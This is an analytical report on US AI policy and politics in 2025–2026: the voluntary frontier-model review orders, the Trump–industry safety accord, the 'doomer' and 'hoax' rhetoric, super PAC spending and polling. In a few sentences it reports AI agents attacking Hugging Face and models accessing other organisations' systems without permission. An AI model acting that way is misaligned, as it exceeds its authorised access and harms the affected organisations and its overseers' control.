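The government wanted to use the model too, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to search Microsoft's products for weaknesses. Meanwhile, other officials were phasing out Anthropic's models because the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to permit "all lawful use" of its technology. Platformer called the position nonsensical, since officials were trying to get around a restriction the administration itself had imposed.

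In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was discussing a working group of officials and technology executives, and possibly a formal government review of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that week to let CAISI test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Some officials publicly compared the plan to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may be sold.

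Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week, gave three explanations: Mythos had "spooked the national security apparatus", other countries were writing their own rules, and David Sacks had lost his post as AI adviser in March. The first has the strongest evidence, because officials were already trying to restrict Mythos. Sacks's departure can't have mattered as much, since even from outside the government he soon helped to stop the plan.

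### The cancelled signing

By late May the White House had divided into three camps, according to Raw Story's summary of a Politico report. Sacks and his allies wanted few rules, so that American companies could stay ahead of China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth led a group that wanted "greater barriers" around models like Mythos because it feared China could get hold of the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, wanted little regulation but hoped companies would volunteer to show the government their models first.

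The draft order followed Bessent and Wiles's approach. It let developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Because this access was voluntary and the draft ruled out any licensing requirement, the comparison with the FDA was already out of date.

The White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign the draft order. He called off the ceremony after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta lobbied against the order overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

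Sacks's description was misleading. The draft's main supporters inside the White House, the Treasury secretary and the chief of staff, wanted minimal regulation and were worried about hackers, not extinction. People who fear extinction mostly want the government to be able to stop a model, which the draft would not have allowed. Musk, who lobbied against the draft alongside Sacks, has warned that AI could kill everyone.

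A senior official told Politico that the order was "postponed", not cancelled, and might need only a changed clause or two. That proved accurate.

### What the June order says

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it he gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system, which works as follows:

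1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building will count as one.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose some of those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to strengthen their defences early.

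The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be before the public does. If a company gave its partners the model a month before general release, the government could start its tests 60 days before that release. The order is therefore a little stronger than the change from 90 days to 30 suggests, at least for companies that release their models in stages.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Draft of May 2026 | Order of June 2026 |
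|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training | Those that pass a threshold of capability | Those above a classified threshold for hacking |
| What the government gets | Reports and test results | Access to the model for up to 90 days | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Can it block a release? | No | No | No |

The June order goes further than Biden's by letting government testers use the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. It is weaker in that developers can refuse and the classified test measures only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. Biden's definition included help with biological weapons and the ability to evade human control.

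Lennett described the draft and the final order as nearly identical apart from the number of days for review. This is some evidence that Trump's concern was delay, the industry's stated objection, since cutting the review by two-thirds dealt with much of that problem. If he had rejected the draft because doomers wanted it, he would have had no reason to sign almost the same text less than two weeks later. Sacks's remark may still have helped to stop the ceremony.

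Neither side was satisfied. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, complained about "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to control other aspects of AI, including the content of model outputs.

Thierer's warning looked better founded within weeks. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Later in June, the administration used export-control law to block Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not contradict the order, which only denies creating such a power itself. But Anthropic learned that the government could stop a release without a licensing law or a published standard for models to meet.

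The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, and the White House presented it at a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials kept the text private and that smaller AI developers were unhappy. Sacks had long argued that oversight would favour large companies over startups. The framework carried that risk even though it was voluntary, because the largest companies could discuss it with officials while others could not read it.

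### From Coxon's resignation to the "hoax" posts

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His warning spread quickly in Washington.

Sacks also co-hosts "All-In", a podcast by technology investors. He and the other hosts spent much of their next episode portraying the reaction to Coxon as an organised "doomer" campaign. According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, they suggested it was a "psyop" (psychological operation) linked to the coming election and to the growing threat from open-source AI. Open-source AI threatened the companies that sell closed models, so the hosts were implying that those companies gained from the alarm.

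Groups that campaign on AI safety probably did try to get Coxon's warning noticed before an election, as most campaigners would. But Coxon is unlikely to have been part of a plot to help the leading companies, because he accused two of them of irresponsibility. Coordinated publicity would not make his warning false either, and OpenAI's agents really had attacked Hugging Face in July.

Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported it. This made "doomer" harder to use, because it would now apply to the leaders of several of the industry's richest companies. In a series of posts on 14 September, Trump went further than "doomer" and called the panic over AI part of a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage America and his legacy. Calling himself "the Hoax Buster", he blamed Democrats for stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia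 investigation, climate change and his impeachments.

In the same posts, Trump asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. Sacks had been saying that they wanted regulations to protect their companies from competition. Both men could be partly right, since a rule might hurt the whole industry but hurt small companies most. Still, Trump's question is a problem for Sacks's theory, because an executive who asks for a rule that would badly damage his own business may believe the danger is real.

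That afternoon Trump phoned Jensen Huang during an interview at the podcast's conference in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump told the crowd that "the whole thing is a hoax". Huang's remarks at the event were more careful, although *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) presented the two men as allies. Huang praised Coxon's "great courage" and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously. He thought predictions that AI would end the world were "not grounded in science", but said that a company should pause or slow down if it felt out of control. Apart from his view of extinction, his position was close to Sacks's advice to the companies, and he treated at least some of the warnings as sincere.

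House Speaker Mike Johnson had responded to Amodei's call a day before Trump's posts, without describing it as a hoax or a plot. He told NBC that he would recall the House to vote on AI "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush into rules it did not understand. Basu reported that Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium and proposed a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies. Neither Johnson nor Trump supported a new law, but Johnson could change his position if someone persuaded him that a particular bill would work, while a person who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to look for one.

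### Was it a test of party loyalty?

According to Basu, some people inside the AI companies feared that any warning about catastrophe would now count as opposition to Trump. They had reason to worry, because Republicans who disagreed with him about climate change or the Russia investigation had often suffered politically, and he had just made AI another such issue.

Several Republicans disagreed with him anyway. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, had backed a slowdown, but he did so before Trump's posts of 14 September, so his statement shows less independence than it seems to. Josh Hawley is a better example. He was investigating AI's "existential risk" when Trump called the danger a hoax, and the next day he and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. Hawley was still calling for new rules at the end of the month.

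John Thune's position is the most significant because he leads the Senate's Republicans and has a large say in which bills reach a vote. He and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on their narrower plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Although the plan would put into law a duty much like the one in the Biden order that Trump had repealed, nobody seems to have called Thune a doomer for it.

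Bipartisan talks in the Senate failed to produce a bill that month, but they were in trouble before Trump's posts. On 11 September, three days before the "hoax" campaign began, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about how far legislation should go. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump opposed regulation. By 29 September, it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

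Trump's opposition probably made a deal less likely, but it would have done so without a label. Senators have little reason to make painful compromises on a bill they expect the president to veto, whether he calls the danger a hoax or merely exaggerated.

Democrats had no common plan for Republicans to support or oppose. Trump could accuse them of spreading panic, but he could not attribute any one bill to the whole party. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called his members together on 15 September to discuss what to do, and former president Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a priority. Democrats' proposals ranged from the ban on superintelligence that Greg Casar had put forward with Sanders to Ruben Gallego's select committee. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews, which was close to what CAISI was already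 doing with several companies.

The clearest partisan block came in the same week as Trump's accord with the companies. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, tried to get an AI safety bill through the Senate, and a Republican objected. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed, so the objection was probably to the subject rather than to Warner. The objection is weak evidence of how many Republicans agreed, because the Senate's quick way of passing a bill requires every member's consent and a single senator can stop it.

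### The September accord

Johnson got his meeting on 29 September. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House also called the Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quoted at length, commits each company to four layers of checks:

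- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team confirms that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
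- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord sets no penalties, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company can choose its own auditor. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four points requires anyone to tell the government or the public what the auditor found.

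Two weeks before he signed the accord, Trump dismissed an AI takeover as a hoax, a narrower claim than saying that AI is harmless. The accord is still hard to reconcile with that remark, because it includes a request that companies monitor whether their models are aligned during training, which is the main concern of the researchers he had ridiculed. Its passage on hacking was a response to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar ones.

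Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump argued against outside oversight when speaking to reporters. He said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Yet the accord's third point requires an auditor to do that. If an auditor chosen by the company can understand its controls, one chosen by the government should be able to as well, provided the government pays enough to hire good people.

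Instead, he proposed relying on the companies' interest in their own survival and on punishing people after the fact. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake", he said, as quoted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies to deal with anyone who used models for harm. The threat to companies was real, since OpenAI was already facing a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

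But the New York Times reported the same day that employees had warned OpenAI's executives about security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that the executives had not heeded them. OpenAI had as much at stake then as it did in September. An internal team with direct access to the board might have prevented this, which supports the accord's second and fourth points. It also supports telling someone outside the company, in case the board makes the same mistake as the executives.

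The people who signed the accord disagreed about what it meant. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the matter as settled, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Amodei called the accord only "a start", as did Zuckerberg, who had lobbied against the much milder-sounding May draft. The text supports them better than it supports Sacks, since it says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Johnson offered no legislation that day. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he promised "steady hands" and said technology had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

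Trump also signed an executive order that day replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, and asked Congress to put the new name into law, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence in the researchers' sense, but the government's new term also covers a chatbot that helps people renew a passport. A campaign against superintelligence could therefore sound like a campaign against all AI. There is no evidence that Trump intended this, and Congress can define the terms in a bill however it likes, but most voters will hear the slogan without reading the bill's definition.

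### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's new AI czar, leads it. In *Trump unveils AI task force*, Ruberry (2026) named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as the other head, while Curi described Scott Kupor as a co-chair. The task force has 120 days, or until 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and decide the federal government's responsibilities.

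All three camps that Politico described in May are represented among the members, who include Sacks, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and Vice President Vance. The Pentagon is divided. Hegseth had wanted more barriers around powerful models, but Emil Michael, another senior Pentagon official, shares Sacks's worry that regulation would slow companies down and reduce competition. Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win. That is probably true, but it does little to settle the dispute over barriers, because Hegseth's group wanted them around Mythos to beat China and Sacks opposed them for the same reason.

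The task force might hear from a wider range of people than the White House had in May. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Religious groups matter because some of them support the president but distrust the technology. The task force does not have to recommend anything they want, however.

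Meanwhile the Commerce Department carried on with its voluntary reviews of top models, even as Kupor stressed the companies' own audits.

Trump's language softened a little when he dealt with China. In September he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president, but after meeting Xi Jinping in November he said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails". Amodei called for a binding law in late November, but this did not change policy. In early December, federal review of frontier models still depended on the developers' consent, apart from whatever officials could do under export-control and other existing laws.

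### How much the labels mattered

The administration changed its policy several times between February 2025 and December 2026, but its language hardly changed. Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in February 2025, Sacks reportedly blamed doomers in May 2026, and Trump talked of a hoax in September. The language therefore cannot explain why policy moved towards review, then away from it, and then towards an accord.

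Events explain the moves towards oversight better than lobbying does. Mythos came before the May draft, and the attacks by AI agents and the public alarm over Coxon came before the accord. Lobbying best explains the retreat in late May, since Trump cancelled the ceremony within hours of phone calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg. In public he cited competition with China, an argument the lobbyists had made to him. It may well have persuaded him, but China's position had not changed overnight, so the calls better explain the timing.

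The labels may have had more effect on how officials described their actions. Officials removed "safety" from the Safety Institute's name but left its work unchanged. They stopped comparing the review to the FDA, and Trump presented the June order as a cybersecurity measure. These choices have other explanations. Mythos was alarming because it could hack, so an order about hacking was a natural response, and the September accord did cover biological threats and alignment. But officials explicitly ruled out licences in both the May draft and the June order, although neither text would have created any. They seem to have expected someone to accuse them of introducing licensing.

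Avoiding the subject of regulation has a drawback for the companies too. A law on federal review would have to specify which models it covered, how long officials could take and how a developer could appeal. The government reviews models without such a law, using a classified test and an unpublished framework. This leaves more to officials' discretion, which opponents of licensing say they fear.

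Amodei had been called a doomer, but two weeks after Trump's posts he signed an agreement with Trump at the White House, because he ran a company whose models the government needed and feared. About 60 Trump allies had asked for mandatory testing in May. As conservatives, they fit the label even less than Amodei did, but they had no company like his and did not get the tests they wanted.

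## Election money, public opinion and the effect of labels

Binding rules for frontier models would need votes in Congress, and in 2026 AI executives and investors spent heavily to influence who was elected to it. One network of campaign groups wanted light rules and another wanted stronger ones. AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

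### Who paid

Most of this money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs have to name their donors, but each network also has a nonprofit that does not have to.

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants a single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's tracker, shows that the network's committees raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, so three households supplied more than 90% of the money raised. In April the network announced a larger total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as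 cash piles up* (2026). The difference may be pledges or gifts to its nonprofit, Build American AI.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It has one super PAC for Democrats and one for Republicans. By 1 December the PAC for Democrats had spent $18.5 million on races, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, and the PAC for Republicans had spent $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. About $23 million of the $29 million the two PACs had raised by the end of September came from the network's own nonprofit, Public First Action.

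Anthropic gave that nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Its July announcement said that neither gift could be used to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026). The nonprofit's campaign money must therefore have come from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. But the restriction has a limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's policy work, other donors' money is free for campaigns. Anthropic's staff have also given directly. Dario Amodei donated $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

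A third operation, Innovation Council Action, said in March that it would spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI agenda. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs the group, and David Sacks endorsed it. According to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, the White House disliked Leading the Future for supporting Democrats as well as Republicans. Almost three months after the announcement, Transformer could find no record that Innovation Council Action had spent anything on an election, and a video the group had posted on YouTube had 15 views.

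| Network | What it wants | Main donors on record | Election spending on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | $37.6 million |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Its own nonprofit; Anthropic staff | $26.4 million |
| Innovation Council Action | Trump's AI agenda | None named | None found by June 2026 |

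Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, was the biggest corporate spender, ahead of both active AI networks. It spent $154.5 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Leading the Future copied Fairshake's methods and shares a strategist with it.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks says that money explains the alarm about AI. He blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, Basu reported. The phrase recalls President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex" and similarly implies that people who earn a living from a threat will exaggerate it. There is no agreed list of who belongs to the complex. The writer Kevin Bass has tried to map the connections between the evaluator METR, organisations close to it, their funders and Anthropic's investors.

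Funding for AI safety is growing quickly, according to figures that *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026) collected from the organisations' own disclosures. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, increased its funding for technical research on AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. METR announced $71 million in commitments within half a year, and the Centre for the Governance of AI spent $11.9 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving draws on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, an Anthropic investor. Two Biden officials joined Anthropic after leaving the government: Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at the National Security Council.

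Sacks infers from such links that the alarm is manufactured. As with METR, shared funders could make people slow to question shared beliefs, but the links do not show that funders decide what researchers conclude. Zhou's account includes a grant that counts against that idea, the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI's president later became one of the largest donors to the network that opposes strict rules.

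The safety-first side and its opponents had similar campaign budgets for the congressional elections. Public First's $26.4 million, plus over $5 million that other safety groups spent on one New York primary, comes to roughly $32 million, compared with $37.6 million for Leading the Future. The safety-first side also has Coefficient Giving's research grants, which for 2025 alone were about twice what all the AI groups spent on those elections. But most technical grants pay for scientists and computing, so campaign budgets are the fairer comparison.

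Research budgets look different when company spending is included. Zhou reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating models, a combined total of at least $400 million a year. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, so concerns that money affects judgments about AI safety apply to that contract as much as to the grants.

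Jensen Huang of Nvidia made an accusation like Sacks's on 10 September, hinting that fear about AI and cybersecurity was helping to sell products. "What better way to create demand than by manufacturing a problem?" he asked. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, so Huang had a much larger financial interest in calming fears about AI than METR has in raising them.

### The Bores primary

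Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a safely Democratic part of Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, more than it spent on any other candidate. Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him, over half of what it had spent on all races by late October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Pro-safety spending for Bores, including by other groups, reached almost $19 million.

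Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Voters had no chance to reject AI regulation in this race. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported. In his victory speech he told the AI companies on both sides that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

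The attacks on Bores also had little to do with whether AI could cause a catastrophe. One of the main attacks was about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's backers. Voters can reject a supporter of AI regulation because of an ad about immigration without changing their minds about AI.

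Supporters of Bores argue that the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores also had millions of dollars of favourable advertising, so nobody can tell how much of any rise came from the backlash. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million in support of Bores's opponent, Lasher, who had been expected to win anyway.

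Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, suggested to Rogelberg that the ads were really aimed at other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that it would punish them for pushing regulation without the industry, and Public First wanted them to know that it would defend them. This could work even if the ads persuaded no voters, and election results would not show whether a legislator had decided against introducing a bill.

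At least one legislator, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was not deterred. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill he had proposed. He criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate, won on the same day Bores lost, and said he would keep working on AI.

### What the ads said

In the ads that news reports describe, candidates and super PACs rarely argued about how fast to develop frontier AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an ad from Leading the Future's Republican arm that called congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The ad mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI.

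In Democratic primaries, the same network had to appeal to different voters. Before the Illinois primaries in March, an activist quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that corporate money was being used to portray candidates as "fearless progressives". Leading the Future and the Anthropic-backed network were sometimes on the same side in Illinois, where both opposed progressives who wanted relatively heavy regulation and higher taxes on the wealthy.

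By the autumn, data centres had become the main AI issue. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews, a Democrat running for the Senate, called the Republican incumbent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Andrews's ads portrayed Graham as more interested in promoting Trump's data centres than in reducing the cost of living, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires". Newsweek reported that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centres, much more than all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

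"Data Center Darline" is also a hostile label, but unlike "accelerationist", it refers to things people can see, such as a building site or an electricity bill. Voters can understand it without having an opinion about superintelligence. None of the ads in these accounts used "doomer" or "accelerationist".

### The November results

AI groups had become more cautious by the general election. The two main networks put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Some backers had also lost enthusiasm. Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back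 down* (Lovely, 2026) attributed the change to pressure from employees. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Leading the Future had spent about $5 million supporting Graham, more than it spent on any other competitive race, but she lost to Andrews. Most of the Republicans that either AI network backed in the closest races also lost. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night, Stan reported.

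The networks could still claim high success rates. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, as had 10 of the 11 Public First supported, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website. But a group can get a record like that by supporting people who would have won without it. A group that backs 25 candidates who each have a 96% chance of winning and three who each have a 50% chance can expect 25 or 26 victories even if its money has no effect.

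The figures for the crypto network Fairshake in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) show this pattern. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, about what chance would give. The article also reports that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive general-election races called. Most of their combined money came from crypto.

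### Why a result does not show what caused it

Newsweek drew a stronger conclusion from the results. It had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, from sceptic to booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. That count alone doesn't show that voters punished support for AI. If about 85% of House Republicans in close districts were boosters, about 13 of any 15 losers would be boosters on average, even if no voter cared about AI. A better test is whether boosters lost more often than other Republicans in similar districts.

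The national swing towards Democrats is a larger problem. Graham and Husted were Republicans in a year when voters were angry about prices and corruption. Suppose Republicans did 8 points worse across comparable states and 10 points worse in South Carolina. Only the extra 2 points would need a local explanation, and data centres would be one possible cause among several, including the candidates' personalities and anything else particular to the state.

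Other big spenders also did badly that night. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that Elon Musk's favoured candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy lost his own race in Ohio. Spending by AI groups may have failed for the same reasons.

In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, and concluded that on average it had about zero effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters cannot simply follow their party. If AI ads changed any results in 2026, they therefore more likely did so in the spring primaries than in November.

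The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters thought about AI, because people were voting on data centres rather than on a candidate's party or personality. But someone can vote against a data centre because of its water use and have no view on whether the government should test frontier models. The safety-first side benefits if having fewer data centres slows AI development, but it cannot count those votes as support for its proposals.

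### What the public thinks

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and before Trump's "hoax" posts in September 2026, Republican and Democratic voters were about equally uneasy. The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Half said they were more concerned than excited, including 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. In earlier Pew surveys, Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats.

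In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 respondents whether they preferred to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if this slowed development, or to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. The first option won by a wide margin, with majorities in both parties. The mention of data security helped it, because someone who only wanted to keep their medical records private would also have chosen it.

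| Date and pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025, Gallup | Keep rules on safety and data security, or develop as fast as possible? | 80% would keep the rules; 88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans |
| June 2025, Pew | More excited or more concerned about AI in daily life? | 50% more concerned; no real party gap |
| March 2026, NBC News | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 57% of voters said yes |
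| May 2026, Gallup | Would you favour or oppose an AI data centre in your community? | About 70% opposed |
| October 2026, AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast? | Most adults said yes |

The October poll suggests that Trump had not persuaded the country as a whole that the alarm was a hoax. It cannot show whether he had changed Republicans' minds, because pollsters had asked different questions earlier in the year. Pollsters could find out by repeating an old question and comparing the change in each party. Pew's question is well suited to this because Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned in 2025. If Republicans' concern has since fallen and Democrats' has not, Trump's posts are a plausible cause, though his support for data centres would be another.

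Politicians have split along party lines over data centres. On Newsweek's scale, where 5 is the most favourable to AI, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. The two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. This fits the campaign, in which Trump championed data centres, Democrats attacked them, and neither party had a single position on frontier models.

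Voters can worry about AI without basing their vote on it. Rogelberg reported in June that Blue Rose Research had asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but ranked only 29th. A politician could therefore oppose a popular AI rule with little political risk, at least until something made voters take notice. The alarm in September and the campaigns against data centres may have moved AI up the list since then.

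### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The AI Now Institute has criticized talk of extinction for distracting from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in a 2025 paper, "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms".

In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harms or as beneficial, and then said how much various risks worried them. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan first, so they cannot choose the analysis that gives the best result.) The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about immediate harms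 than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the criticism, in which people who worry more about one AI risk must worry less about others. It doesn't settle AI Now's complaint, which was mainly about governments. Even if citizens can worry about both extinction and discrimination, a Senate committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for discrimination. Reading a few headlines also influences people much less than months of news coverage.

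### Do labels change minds?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether calling someone a "doomer" or an "accelerationist" changes support for AI policy. Research on other subjects suggests that the person using a label may matter more than the label.

People often follow their party on policy. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, liberal students supported a harsh welfare plan if they thought Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if they thought Republicans did. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) found something similar with Trump, who had taken both sides on several issues. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position, liberal or conservative, they were told he held.

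Trump's "hoax" posts could have the same effect on AI. But party cues are weaker when people know what a policy would do. John Bullock (2011) gave partisans substantial information about a proposal and found that the information affected their views at least as much as their party's position did. Voters who have only heard that "doomers" want to regulate AI are therefore easier to sway than voters who know that a bill requires a safety test.

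The evidence on hostile names is mixed:

- Michael Wood (2016) found that calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" did not make people believe it less. One of his two experiments used a mock news article about a corruption scandal and had 802 participants.
- Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2011) asked 2,267 Americans whether the planet's climate was changing. Only 44% of Republicans agreed when the question said "global warming", but 60% did when it said "climate change". The wording made almost no difference to Democrats.
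- Nadia Bashir and colleagues (2013) found that people saw typical feminists and environmentalists as militant or eccentric, and that this made them less willing to adopt the behaviour those activists recommended.

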